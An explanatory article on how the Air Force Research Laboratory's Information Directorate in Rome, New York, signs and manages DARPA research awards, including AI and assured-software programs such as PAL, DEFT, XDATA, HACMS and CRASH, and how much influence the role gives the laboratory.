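# The Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, as contracting agent for DARPA's AI programs

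## What does a contracting agent do for DARPA?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the part of the US Department of Defense that pays for high-risk research. It runs no laboratories. Universities, companies and institutes, which officials call performers, do the work. A government office has to sign an agreement with each performer, keep track of what it delivers and close out the agreement at the end. Sometimes one of DARPA's own offices does this, but often it is done by a contracting agent, which is an Army, Navy or Air Force office that acts on DARPA's behalf with DARPA's money.

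The Information Directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) in Rome, New York, often called simply Rome, is one of these agents. It also develops information technology for the Air Force. *Information Directorate Overview* (Belk, 2010), by its then director, gives a staff of 1,306, including on-site contractors and outside collaborators; 389 were government scientists and engineers. The directorate also had its own contracting and finance divisions, which a laboratory needs to handle another organization's awards. An undated slide, *DoD Labs*, lists the defense laboratories that can award and administer research contracts, and identifies Rome as the Air Force's choice "for IT and especially AI".

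DARPA divides its programs among six technical offices. The most important one for AI has changed its name twice. The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) funded much of the early research on computing and networks. The Information Innovation Office (I2O) took over its work in 2010 and ran DARPA's main programs in AI, software and cybersecurity. On 20 May 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that I2O would be renamed IPTO. Announcements and awards from the years in between use the name I2O.

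### Why DARPA uses agents

In 2012 DARPA said on its contracting page that the military services entered into "the bulk" of its awards, while its own Contracts Management Office signed awards in "select, critical technology areas". It used the services because they help with transition, which means moving research results into use by the forces. Presumably a service engineer who has followed a project for years is better placed to find a use for the result than someone who first sees it at the end. By 2016 DARPA had changed "the bulk" to "most" but kept the rest of the explanation.

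The legal basis for using contracting agents is Department of Defense Directive 5134.10, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)* (2013). It allows DARPA's director to "place funded work orders" with organizations of the military departments, and to enter into and administer contracts "directly or through a Military Department". The director must also use existing government systems and services where possible, to avoid duplication. This is a second reason to use agents, since a laboratory like Rome already employs contracting officers.

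DARPA may set the procedures the services follow when doing its work. The services must help DARPA, but only within available resources and as the two sides have agreed, so a laboratory seems to have some room to decline work. The directive was due to expire on 7 May 2023 unless the department renewed it, so it is safest to read it as the rule for the decade after 2013.

The same directive gave DARPA's director the powers of the head of a contracting activity, so DARPA can also sign its own contracts. Its Contracts Management Office, which signs them, was in place by 2012. According to DARPA's contracting page as of August 2026, the office has authority over every kind of award. The page no longer includes the sentence about the military services. DARPA may have moved work in-house, or someone may just have shortened the page. The page doesn't show how many awards DARPA signs itself and how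 many its agents sign.

DARPA still uses contracting agents. In guidance on small-business awards, DARPA (2025) listed the offices it typically relies on for contracting: the Air Force, the Army, the Navy, the Department of the Interior, NASA and its own Contracts Management Office.

### One award, from idea to closeout

DARPA (2023) gives the fullest account of the process in a guide that sets rules for its own staff and for any agent that makes awards from its announcements.

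An award starts with a program manager, the DARPA official who designs a program and directs the research. The program manager drafts a broad agency announcement, a public call for research proposals on a stated theme. Federal rules allow this kind of call only for basic and applied research, and for development not tied to a specific system. Lawyers, security staff, the director of the technical office and a contracting officer review the draft. The head of the Contracts Management Office, or a delegate, approves it, even if an agent will sign the awards. Proposers then normally have at least 45 days to respond.

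A real announcement follows the same path. DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025), posted on 28 November 2025, is a general call covering AI, secure software, cybersecurity and the information domain. A proposer first sends in an abstract. If DARPA likes the idea, it invites a full proposal, which consists of a technical volume, a cost volume and a summary slide. Reviewers apply four criteria, in descending order of importance:

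- scientific and technical merit
- contribution to DARPA's mission
- plans for resilient software, where relevant
- realistic costs

A proposer who succeeds at this point enters negotiations, and the award comes later. The previous year's call, DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2024), made the abstract optional and had no software criterion, but the sequence was otherwise the same. That announcement did not name the office that would sign the award.

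DARPA suspended the 2025 call on 21 May 2026, the day after it announced the office's new name. As of 9 June, only proposers who already had written encouragement could submit, according to G2Xchange's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide*.

The program manager leads the review and picks the reviewers. Reviewers must be government employees but can come from outside DARPA, so an engineer at the Rome laboratory is eligible. If DARPA expects any award under a program's announcement to exceed $2 million, at least three reviewers must read each proposal. Reviewers judge each proposal against the published criteria, not against other proposals, and mark it selectable or not selectable.

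The program manager compares proposals and recommends which ones to fund, staying within the budget and taking risk into account. The program manager can overrule a reviewer by giving the reasons in writing. The scientific review official, generally the director of the technical office, makes the final decision and may approve the recommendations, order a second review, substitute other choices or withdraw the program's funding. The program manager then writes to all the proposers with the outcome.

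The agent's role begins when DARPA sends it the money, and it makes no decisions in that role before then. To send the money, the director of the technical office signs a Military Interdepartmental Purchase Request (MIPR), the form that one defense organization uses to fund a purchase by another. The contracting officer also needs the selected proposal, the reviews, the program manager's summary and the review official's memorandum before negotiations can begin. For small-business awards, DARPA tells companies to allow four to six weeks after the selection letter for an agent to contact them, and warns that the letter does not commit DARPA to make an award.

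The agent's contracting officer negotiates and signs awards, and has the legal authority to change or terminate them. According to AFRL's description of its contracting division in Rome, a procurement analyst serves as liaison with DARPA on new programs and obligations (money the government has legally committed). Contracting staff help the engineers finish the statement of work and the list of reports the performer must submit. Price analysts advise on whether the costs are reasonable. A contracting branch then negotiates the terms and makes the award.

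DARPA's own contracting office does much the same work when DARPA signs its own agreements. *DARPA Contracting* (Nuckols 2025) describes a "fact-finding" stage in which staff ask for evidence on labor rates, vendor quotes and subcontractors. To avoid most of the negotiation that follows, DARPA publishes model terms with its solicitations. In the 2025 I2O call, it also asks proposers to mark up the model agreement and submit it with their proposals. The government alone chooses the type of award and decides whether the work counts as fundamental research, which performers can ordinarily publish without restriction.

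After the award is signed, the program manager continues to direct the research through milestones, reports and technical meetings. An engineer at the contracting agent serves as technical monitor, following progress and reviewing the reports. Formal changes go through the contracting officer. Nuckols explains that the government can add the next installment of money on its own signature, but adding a task also requires the performer's agreement. A performer that needs more time at no extra cost has to ask the contracting officer at least 30 days before the end date and copy the program manager on the request.

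How the performer is paid depends on the award. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the kind of procurement contract DARPA uses, the performer invoices for what it has spent and must have an accounting system that government auditors have found adequate. Under a prototype agreement, the performer is paid at milestones, either at a fixed price or according to what it has spent. The 2013 directive required a service that received DARPA funds to record the transactions accurately, completely and on time.

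At the end, the performer delivers a final report, which the technical monitor reviews. The contracting branch then closes out the award by settling what is still owed, confirming that everything due has arrived, and retiring the file.

### Types of award and how to read an award number

DARPA's guide distinguishes four main kinds of award.

- A procurement contract buys property or services for the government's direct benefit, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation.
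- A grant supports research for a public purpose, and the agency does not expect to be substantially involved in the work.
- A cooperative agreement has the same purpose as a grant, but the agency does expect substantial involvement.
- An other transaction is an agreement for research or a prototype whose clauses the two sides can negotiate, free of the Federal Acquisition Regulation and the usual grant rules.

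Universities are the natural recipients of grants, but Nuckols notes that grants do not suit many DARPA programs because the work involves prototypes or controlled information. A program's announcement can also exclude grants. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2016 call from I2O, offered only contracts, cooperative agreements and other transactions.

The type of award is visible in its number, along with the office that signed it. Take FA8750-12-2-0020:

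| Part of the number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| FA8750 | The office that signed: Rome |
| 12 | Fiscal year 2012 |
| 2 | Cooperative agreement |
| 0020 | Serial number |

In the third position a C stands for a contract and a 1 for a grant, while other transactions commonly have a 9. The year takes a little care, since the federal fiscal year begins on 1 October. That is why the I2O call of November 2025 has the number HR001126S0001, with a 26 in it. (The S marks a solicitation, and recent numbers omit the hyphens.)

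HR0011 is the code for DARPA's own contracting office. For example, DARPA itself signed contract HR001121C0085 with the defense company BAE Systems on 19 February 2021 (SAM Daily, *Award notice for I2O Office-Wide BAA*, 2021). Two other codes often appear in DARPA-funded research, FA8650 for the Air Force laboratory's contracting operation at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio and W911NF for the Army contracting office that serves the Army Research Office in North Carolina.

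These codes identify the office that signed an award, not the agency that paid for it. Rome uses FA8750 for the Air Force's own research as well as for DARPA's, so a list of FA8750 awards includes some that DARPA did not fund. An announcement with an HR0011 number can also lead to an award with an FA8750 number, because DARPA ran the competition and Rome signed the award. To tie an award to DARPA, a reader needs something besides the prefix, such as a program name or an acknowledgment of DARPA funding.

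### How old is the role?

The Rome laboratory traces its role as DARPA's agent back to ARPANET, an experimental network and forerunner of the internet that DARPA began to build in the late 1960s, when it was still called ARPA. Belk's 2010 briefing includes a timeline of the laboratory's achievements, which lists "DARPA's agent for ARPANET" among entries on satellite communication and Russian-to-English machine translation. The timeline covers the laboratory's years as the Rome Air Development Center, then as Rome Laboratory, and now as a directorate.

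The label is weak evidence because Belk attached no contract number, date or performer to it, and the slide was part of an overview meant to show the laboratory at its best. The label is also ambiguous, because ARPANET was the work of several organizations. One company built the switching computers, while universities and research institutes connected their machines, measured the traffic and kept the directories. Rome could have been the agent for all of that work or for a single piece.

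A researcher could decide between the two readings by checking the numbers on the original contracts, because military contract numbers of that period also began with a code for the office that signed, though the codes were different. Without a matching code, the briefing supports only the smaller claim that Rome acted as agent for some part of ARPANET. It doesn't establish whether Rome ever signed for the whole network.

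## Which AI and assured-software programs did Rome handle?

DARPA's own award lists are the best evidence of which programs Rome handled. The lists for fiscal 2009 and 2015 give each award's number, performer, agent, program and obligation, and the 2015 list also gives the program manager's name. If an award number starts with FA8750 and DARPA names the Information Directorate as agent, it is safe to say that Rome handled the award.

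The contract number and the named agent occasionally don't match. In 2009 DARPA named the Air Force's Sensors Directorate in Ohio as agent for FA8750-05-C-0237, an award to Michigan Technological University with a Rome number. Perhaps Rome signed it and Ohio took over later. The awards credited to Rome below have both a Rome number and Rome as the named agent, except those from the 1990s, which these lists don't cover.

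Slides by Duchak (2013), then the directorate's director, include a chart of about 30 "collaborative DARPA programs". This is weaker evidence because "collaborative" could mean signing contracts, giving technical help or both. The chart includes Machine Reading, DEFT, XDATA, CRASH and HACMS, and the award lists confirm that Rome signed awards for all five.

### Planning, assistants and machine reading

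In the 1990s DARPA and what was then Rome Laboratory ran a joint initiative on automated planning and scheduling, mostly for military logistics. Its best-known product was the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which helped planners schedule the movement of troops and equipment to Saudi Arabia before the 1991 Gulf War. Rome Laboratory was clearly a partner, since its name was part of the initiative's, but that doesn't establish which contracts the laboratory signed.

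The record is better for PAL, the Personalized Assistant that Learns. PAL was meant to produce software that could help people with office and command-post work and get better at it by learning from them. SRI International, a research institute in California, led the largest project, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes (CALO). In fiscal 2009 DARPA obligated about $3.1 million to SRI and $427,250 to Intelligent Software Solutions for PAL, both through Rome.

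CALO is famous mainly for leading to Siri, a company that SRI spun off, drawing on the work, and that Apple bought in 2010. In an overview of the Rome directorate, the Air Force Research Laboratory (2023) listed CALO among its "Historic Moments from the Labs". That slightly overstates Rome's role in the contracting, because SRI's original CALO contract, from 2003, has a number (NBCHD030010) that belongs to a contracting office of the Department of the Interior. The SRI contract on the 2009 list, FA8750-07-D-0185, dates from fiscal 2007, so Rome seems to have contracted for a later stage of the work.

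PAL also had a military use. Duchak listed it among the technologies moving into service, paired with WebTAS, a government-owned toolkit for combining and displaying data from different sources. The slide does not show how many people used the combination or whether it helped them.

By 2009 a related program, MALTA, had overtaken PAL in Rome. SRI alone received $13.0 million for it that year on one contract. In a slide, Duchak described MALTA's goal as systems that could reason, learn, take instruction, explain their actions and respond robustly, which was ambitious for 2009. The slide doesn't show how much of this MALTA achieved.

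Machine Reading tackled a narrower problem. A database can answer questions only about facts that someone has entered in the right form, while most of what people know is in ordinary prose. The program paid for software that would read the prose and produce facts that a reasoning program could use. Rome signed four contracts that appear on the fiscal 2009 list:

- SRI International, $4.0 million
- BBN Technologies, $3.4 million
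- IBM, $2.3 million
- Science Applications International Corporation, $1.7 million

Rome's AI work that year also included a hardware program called Analog Logic, for which it handled a $6.0 million obligation to Lyric Semiconductor, a company designing chips that calculate with probabilities.

### Text, data and machine learning in fiscal 2015

By fiscal 2015 Rome was handling several large I2O programs at once. The table shows how many entries six of them had on DARPA's list. An award can have more than one entry, and the amounts are obligations for that year alone.

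| Program | Entries under Rome | Entries under other offices | Largest entry under Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRASH | 3 | 5 | SRI International, $1.4 million |
| DEFT | 17 | 3 | Raytheon BBN, $3.8 million |
| HACMS | 11 | 1 | Rockwell Collins, $5.0 million |
| MUSE | 9 | 1 | Leidos, $2.4 million |
| PPAML | 13 | 1 | BAE Systems, $2.0 million |
| XDATA | 18 | 6 | Canadian Commercial Corporation, $3.8 million |

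The outside entries for every program include Schafer Corporation, which had a contract through a Navy office in Charleston. The same contract appears under most I2O programs that year, so it probably paid for general support to DARPA. If so, Rome signed every research award that HACMS, MUSE and PPAML funded in fiscal 2015.

DEFT (Deep Exploration and Filtering of Text) addressed much the same problem as Machine Reading, with more emphasis on implied meaning. Fifteen of Rome's 17 DEFT awards were cooperative agreements, nearly all with universities, including $3.0 million to the University of Pennsylvania and $1.7 million to Columbia. BBN had two DEFT contracts, the one in the table and a smaller one that DARPA signed itself.

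*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), a well-known paper that came out of DEFT, describes a way to turn each word into a list of numbers based on how often it occurs near other words. Words with similar meanings end up with similar lists, which lets programs calculate with word meanings. Researchers used GloVe very widely before switching to language models that take the whole sentence into account. Pennington, Socher and Manning, all at Stanford, acknowledged DEFT award FA8750-13-2-0040. DARPA's 2015 list has that number beside Stanford, with $702,223 and Rome as the agent.

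XDATA funded tools to analyze data sets that were too large, messy or incomplete for existing software. Recipients included universities, the software companies Kitware and Continuum Analytics, and the Canadian Commercial Corporation, a state-owned company that signs contracts on behalf of Canadian suppliers. Rome handled most of the entries, but the largest, $7.9 million to Sotera Defense Solutions, went through an Army office.

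The University of California, Berkeley received $825,000 that year under XDATA award FA8750-12-2-0331. Gonzalez, Xin, Dave and colleagues (2014) credited the award in *GraphX*, which describes a system for analyzing networks such as the links between web pages. GraphX runs on Spark, Berkeley's software for spreading a large calculation over many computers. Spark became a standard tool in industry, but it already existed when XDATA began, so the award supported its growth rather than the original idea.

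Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning (PPAML) aimed to make machine-learning systems easier to build. Normally a specialist designs a model and writes the code that fits it to data. In probabilistic programming, the user describes how the data might have arisen, including the uncertain parts, and general-purpose software infers the likely causes from the data. The hard part is making that software fast enough for realistic problems. BAE Systems and Galois, a company that specializes in high-assurance software, each received about $2.0 million through Rome in fiscal 2015. Stanford received $1.5 million and MIT $1.3 million.

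MUSE (Mining and Understanding Software Enclaves) applied data analysis to software. Its premise was that a very large collection of existing programs contains patterns that could help a computer find mistakes in new code, repair them, or write code from a description. Rice University received $1.5 million, and SRI received slightly less. Suresh Jagannathan managed both MUSE and PPAML.

### CRASH and computers that resist attack

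CRASH stands for Clean-slate design of Resilient, Adaptive, Secure Hosts. Most computers still use basic designs from a time when few machines were on a network, with security patched in later. CRASH researchers explored how to design a computer from scratch with attackers in mind.

Rome shared this program with the Sensors Directorate in Ohio. Each had three entries in fiscal 2015, though Rome's were larger. SRI's contract, FA8750-10-C-0237, led to one of the program's most lasting results, a processor design that SRI developed with the University of Cambridge. *The CHERI Capability Model* (Woodruff, Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2014) describes the design and cites the contract.

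CHERI deals with a very common kind of flaw in how programs use pointers, the memory addresses they use to keep track of data. On an ordinary processor, a faulty program can follow a pointer past the end of the data it was meant for, and attackers exploit this to read secrets or take control. CHERI attaches limits and permissions to the pointer, and the processor checks them each time the program uses the pointer. The chip designer Arm later built a prototype processor based on the idea.

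### HACMS and software with proofs

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) paid researchers to build vehicle software with mathematical proofs that certain kinds of flaw were absent. A modern vehicle is a network of computers, so an attacker who gets in through a weak connection, such as a radio or a maintenance port, may be able to reach the brakes or the flight controls. Testing can find some of the flaws that allow this, but it can't show that none are left.

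Rome's awards for HACMS went to companies, universities and research institutes. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, received $5.0 million in fiscal 2015 under other transaction agreement FA8750-12-9-0179. SRI received $3.5 million. Carnegie Mellon and Princeton received about $1.6 million each under cooperative agreements, and HRL Laboratories, a research company, had a contract worth $1.5 million that year.

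*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) cites two pieces of software as evidence that proofs had become practical for useful systems. Launchbury was the DARPA program manager for HACMS in fiscal 2015, so the paper is an insider's account, but other researchers can check the proofs by computer.

One of the two is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which parts of the memory and which devices. The designers of seL4 proved that it is functionally correct, meaning that the code does what its formal specification says in every case the specification covers. As Fisher and colleagues explain, this rules out several familiar flaws:

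- buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the space set aside for its data
- null pointer exceptions, where it tries to use an address that points to nothing
- use-after-free errors, where it goes on using memory that it has already given up

The proofs also cover integrity and confidentiality, which roughly means that a program running on seL4 can't change or read another program's data without permission. In a vehicle, this matters more than the absence of any single bug, because it lets engineers run software they don't trust alongside software they do.

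CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions for the processor. If the translation is wrong, a proof about the source code may not hold for the program that runs. CompCert comes with a proof that the assembly code it produces is equivalent to the C source.

Both projects began before HACMS and outside the United States, so their original proofs did not result from Rome's awards. HACMS applied the approach to working vehicles. Fisher and colleagues attribute the wider progress to faster processors, more automation, better shared infrastructure and specialized logics. They also stress that researchers now write the code and its proof together instead of trying to verify finished software.

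DARPA then had hackers attack the vehicles. In the best-known test, in 2015, they attacked Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter able to fly without a pilot. The hackers started with access to one part of its onboard computer system but failed to reach the flight controls in the six weeks they had.

This result is impressive because the hackers were given access that a real attacker would have had to gain first. But it comes from one team testing one aircraft for six weeks. The proofs support a more general claim, but only about the properties and components they cover. They also depend on the specification being right and the hardware behaving as the proof assumes. A verified kernel doesn't make the other programs on the aircraft correct, but it can stop a fault in one of them from spreading.

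### Other assured-software work in Rome

Rome also handled awards for Crowd Sourced Formal Verification, which turned parts of a software proof into games that the public could play. In fiscal 2015, SRI received $1.6 million for it and Galois received $1.2 million. BRASS (Building Resource Adaptive Software Systems), which was just starting, aimed to create software that keeps working as the hardware and other programs around it change. Rome handled eight BRASS awards, most of them between $650,000 and $790,000.

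In the Cyber Grand Challenge, computer systems competed to find and patch software flaws without human help. Rome signed contracts with three of the competitors, GrammaTech, ForAllX and the University of California, Berkeley, and each received about $750,000 in fiscal 2015. Rome also paid companies that supported the contest, such as Cromulence.

### AI programs that used other agents

Many of DARPA's AI contracts did not go through Rome, and in fiscal 2009 DARPA often awarded the largest ones itself. BBN received $23.1 million directly from DARPA for GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation), a program to translate and analyze foreign speech and text. That is more than twice the combined funding for Rome's four Machine Reading contracts.

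The Sensors Directorate in Ohio handled a DARPA program called Deep Learning. The program was small, with $601,901 for Net-Scale Technologies and $264,948 for Stanford, but it was arguably closer to today's AI than anything Rome was handling at the time. *GloVe*, which was partly funded by a Rome award, also acknowledges the Stanford contract, FA8650-10-C-7020, so its funding came through more than one agent.

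Several AI programs on the 2015 list bypassed Rome entirely or almost entirely:

- Big Mechanism, on software that reads scientific papers and assembles the causes and effects they describe, went mainly through the Army Research Office.
- Communicating with Computers, on easier two-way communication between people and machines, also went mainly through the Army Research Office.
- RATS (Robust Automatic Transcription of Speech), on recognizing speech in noisy recordings, was mostly under DARPA's own contracts.
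- Insight, on combining intelligence from many sensors, used several agents, but DARPA itself signed the largest award, $27.0 million to BAE Systems.

DARPA also divided its assured-software programs among different agents. The Army Research Office signed the research awards for SafeWare, a program on making code hard to reverse-engineer. A Navy center in San Diego signed those for VET, a program on checking commercial software and firmware for hidden malicious functions. Cortical Processor, a program on computing methods inspired by the brain, was divided among four agents. Rome's awards included about $1 million each to Northrop Grumman and Brain Corporation.

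A program's subject therefore doesn't predict its contracting agent very well, and its program manager may be a better predictor. Jagannathan used Rome for PPAML, MUSE and BRASS, and Paul Cohen used the Army Research Office for Big Mechanism and Communicating with Computers. But Michael Hsieh used Rome for Crowd Sourced Formal Verification and the Army for SafeWare, so this is a tendency at most.

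I2O's later programs can't be assigned to Rome just because they came from the same office. In *DARPA I2O Demystified*, Keromytis (2017) grouped PPAML, Communicating with Computers and Explainable AI under the heading "Partner with machines". Rome handled PPAML, and the Army handled most of Communicating with Computers. Explainable AI, which aimed at machine-learning systems whose decisions people could understand, began too late to appear on the 2015 list. Keromytis didn't name its contracting agent, but an award number would identify it.

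## How much influence does the role give Rome over AI research?

On one view, DARPA decides what to study and whom to pay, and the Rome laboratory only turns those decisions into signed agreements. On the other, Rome shapes the research, because its engineers advise DARPA and follow the projects while its contracting officers negotiate the terms.

DARPA mostly decides the research topics and who does the work. Rome has more influence over practical matters, such as how long an award takes to sign, and over which results the Air Force uses.

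### Choosing topics and performers

*Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) describes DARPA's program managers as having unusual freedom. They create their own programs, while those at the National Science Foundation (NSF) generally inherit existing ones. NSF managers must also use peer-review panels and choose projects mainly by the panels' rankings. DARPA's managers don't need outside peer review, and they can end a project that isn't working and spend the money elsewhere. DARPA keeps these powers when it sends the money to an agent such as Rome.

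Rome could still have some influence before DARPA makes its choices. The Congressional Research Service noted that some program ideas come from the military services, which tell DARPA what they need. Engineers at a service laboratory are well placed to suggest such ideas, but the Service was describing DARPA in general and gave no example from Rome.

Service engineers also help judge proposals. For the small-business track of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI systems that find and fix software flaws, DARPA used a panel that included experts from the Air Force Research Laboratory (DARPA, 2024). The judges scored each company's concept on feasibility, technical soundness, open-source strategy and overall quality, and DARPA selected the seven teams with the highest scores, so the judges had real influence over who took part. But the laboratory has several sites, and DARPA didn't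 identify Rome as the source of its judges. An engineer can also serve on such a panel when the laboratory isn't the contracting agent.

Rome has much more power when it spends the Air Force Research Laboratory's own research budget than when it works for DARPA. For example, the laboratory's *Foundations of Trusted Systems* is an open call for applied research with a Rome number, FA8750-25-S-7001. The laboratory sets the theme and runs the competition, which gives Rome a direct influence on assured software.

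*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a study of Defense Department grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023, argues that military funders and AI researchers set research agendas together. If so, a lot depends on who writes the solicitation, and DARPA writes it for its own programs.

### The terms of an award

Award terms can matter to a researcher as much as the research topic. A publication clause, for example, can determine whether a student may use the work in a thesis. But many of these terms are settled before a proposal reaches Rome.

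Contracting officers had little say over whether researchers could publish, because the type of funding and the place of work decided most cases. DARPA's *Cyber Fast Track (CFT)* (2011), an announcement for a computer-security program, describes the rules. Under Defense Department policy, applied research done under contract on a university campus normally counted as fundamental, so researchers could publish it, with a rare exception for work likely to reveal critical details of military systems. The same research done in a company's offices did not count as fundamental, and the company needed written approval from DARPA's Public Release Center to publish it.

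DARPA, rather than Rome, also set the rules on foreign researchers. It allowed people and organizations from outside the United States to take part if they complied with export-control law, security regulations and any nondisclosure agreements. Rome's awards included foreign performers, such as those behind the Canadian Commercial Corporation's contract for XDATA.

Data rights leave more to negotiate. Under one common arrangement, government purpose rights, the government can freely use and modify technical data internally. It can also let outsiders use the data, but only for government purposes, so the performer keeps the commercial market. Proposers to Cyber Fast Track had to list any data or software they wanted to restrict and explain why. DARPA's reviewers then considered whether the restrictions would make the technology harder to put to use. A contracting officer may negotiate the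 final wording, but by then DARPA has considered the main issue.

Rome may also have some discretion over the type of award, because DARPA's announcements often allow several. Nearly all of Rome's DEFT awards were cooperative agreements, but DARPA's award lists don't show whether Rome or DARPA preferred them.

The choice of agent can affect the schedule of research on human subjects. In 2011 the Defense Department required its own review as well as one by the performer's ethics board, and the service managing the award had its own process for the department's review. DARPA warned that the ethics board could take one to three months and the department another three to six. The performer couldn't spend DARPA's money on the human-subjects research until both had approved it. A project that tested an AI assistant on volunteers could therefore be delayed by about nine months, depending partly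 on how quickly the Air Force did its review.

### Technical monitors, final reports and adoption

The influence of Rome's technical monitors is hard to measure because advice given in meetings rarely leaves a public record. They may matter most when DARPA's staff change. The Congressional Research Service reported that program managers generally stay for three to five years and that about a quarter leave each year. Some critics think this turnover causes DARPA to lose institutional memory. An engineer in Rome who has followed a project from the start may know it better than a program manager who has just inherited it. But DARPA's program manager sets the milestones and decides whether the project deserves more money.

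Final reports can make Rome's role look larger than it was. The laboratory publishes many of them in its own series, with its name on the cover and a number beginning AFRL-RI-RS-TR. However, the performer writes the report, which carries a standard notice that publication doesn't mean the government approves of the findings. The cover is good evidence that Rome managed the award, but not that its engineers did the research or chose the topic.

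Rome has its clearest influence after the research is done. According to Duchak's 2013 briefing, the laboratory managed Firestarter, a fund of $7 million to $9 million a year for moving working prototypes into operations. Its successes included packet-analysis and forensic tools for the 24th Air Force, which ran the service's cyber operations. Duchak didn't trace these tools to DARPA programs, but a fund like this lets a laboratory continue developing a promising result after DARPA's money ends. This affects what the military uses more than what researchers study, although a performer who hopes for Air Force customers has a reason to listen to Rome's engineers.

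DARPA also has influence over the laboratory. In fiscal 2012, by Duchak's figures, DARPA provided $197.5 million of the directorate's $902.7 million in funding, more than the $177.2 million from the Air Force's science and technology budget. Most of DARPA's money presumably went on to performers, but the laboratory still had good reason to keep such a large customer happy.

### Cyber Fast Track as a test case

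Duchak wrote that "AFRL executes and manages" Cyber Fast Track, which sounds like much more than signing contracts. The program dealt with security, not AI, but it is a useful test of what such a phrase means because it came from I2O, the office behind many of the AI programs that Rome handled.

The program was the idea of Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, also called Mudge, who had become a DARPA program manager. He wanted to fund small firms and independent researchers who had never worked for the government. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Hat 2011* (2011), Zatko complained that the old approach often required a team to write a proposal and about eight months to get the money. Route Fifty's *DOD is looking to fund a few good hackers* (2011) reported a plan for 20 to 100 short projects a year, each costing well under $1 million.

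To speed things up, DARPA used a company on a federal supply schedule, a list of vendors with terms the government has already negotiated. The company held the main contract, and each researcher became its subcontractor. DARPA set out the process as follows:

1. The researcher sent DARPA a proposal of no more than 16 pages, for work lasting less than a year.
2. DARPA reviewed it and decided whether to fund it.
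3. The company signed a fixed-price subcontract with the researcher within about 10 working days of DARPA's decision.
4. The researcher received a payment for each deliverable, such as a report or a piece of code.
5. An independent team tested the finished work.

GovLoop's *DARPA’s Cyber Fast Track adds agility to research funding* reported that approval of the first seven contracts took a mean of seven days and a median of four. With another 10 working days for the subcontract, a typical researcher would have waited about three weeks instead of eight months. The sample is small and comes from the program's first two months, when it probably had the most attention, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

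*Cyber Fast Track* (2012), a notice from the Air Force Research Laboratory's contracting office in Rome, announced a justification for limiting competition on modification 10 of order HR0011-11-F-0002. HR0011 is DARPA's code, so DARPA seems to have placed the original order and Rome seems to have handled at least one later change. The phrase "executes and manages" fits this evidence if it means running the main contract.

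DARPA itself decided which hackers to fund and what research they could publish. The company signed the subcontracts, collected the deliverables and passed requests for publication to DARPA. The laboratory described the program as its own to manage, but there is no sign that Rome chose the hackers.

DARPA's design also accounts for most of the speed. But Rome had its own fast contracting arrangement, the $300 million Agile Cyber Technology, under which Duchak reported awards in less than two months. A contracting office can affect how soon research starts, which matters most to small companies that can't wait.

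Cyber Fast Track also had a lasting effect on who works for DARPA. When DARPA (2022) announced the teams for HARDEN, a program to stop attackers from exploiting unintended behavior in software, it described several as direct descendants of Cyber Fast Track and the Cyber Grand Challenge.

### A rule that Rome would only have applied

Some of the most important terms in an award are set at much higher levels of government than Rome. One is overhead, the percentage added to a university's direct costs, such as salaries and equipment, to cover shared costs such as buildings and administration. Universities negotiate their overhead rates with the federal government, and contracting officers normally have to accept them.

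In 2025 the Defense Department tried to cap universities' overhead rate at 15%. For a hypothetical university with a rate of 55%, the overhead on $1 million of eligible direct costs would have dropped from $550,000 to $150,000. The University of Michigan told researchers that the cap covered existing awards as well as new ones. Rome would have had to apply the cap to universities working on DARPA programs, whatever its engineers thought of the effect on the research.

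The department issued the policy in June 2025, and universities and their associations sued within days, according to the American Council on Education's *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates* (2026). Judge Brian Murphy temporarily blocked the cap on 17 June. On 18 July he granted a preliminary injunction protecting the universities that had sued and the members of three associations. In that ruling, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2025), he noted that this was the government's fourth attempt at such a policy and that courts in the same district had stopped the other three.

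On 10 October 2025, Murphy set the policy aside as "arbitrary and capricious" (Bloomberg Law, *Research Universities Defeat DoD Cap on Research Cost Rates*, 2025). The government appealed, but on 10 February 2026 it asked to drop the appeal, according to the Association of American Universities. By April the litigation over all four caps was finished and the American Council on Education and its fellow plaintiffs had won every case, so the Defense Department's cap is not in force.

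### Who gets credit for the research?

Researchers usually thank their funders in a paper, and a single award made through Rome can lead them to name both DARPA and the laboratory. The GloVe paper, for example, credits DARPA's DEFT program and the Air Force Research Laboratory for the same award. Anyone counting funders from these acknowledgments would count the laboratory as a second one, although the money came from DARPA.

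When DARPA signs an award itself, a paper can thank DARPA alone for it. *NSF-SciFy* (2025), a paper on extracting scientific claims from NSF's award database, thanks DARPA for agreement HR00112520300 and doesn't mention the Air Force. It also thanks NSF, Schmidt Sciences and an intelligence research agency for separate awards. A paper that names several organizations may therefore have had several sources of money or just one, and the award numbers are the best way to tell.

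Large studies of AI funding avoid this problem by using broader categories. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from 10 leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It takes funders' names from Scopus, a publication database that gets them mainly from acknowledgments, and separates companies from public and non-profit funders. It reports that 61% of papers from 2018 to 2022 had a named funder. Public or non-profit bodies funded 51% of papers, and large technology companies funded 10%. Because DARPA and the Air Force laboratory both belong in the public group, a paper that thanks both should count only once, and the 51% can't be used to estimate Rome's share.

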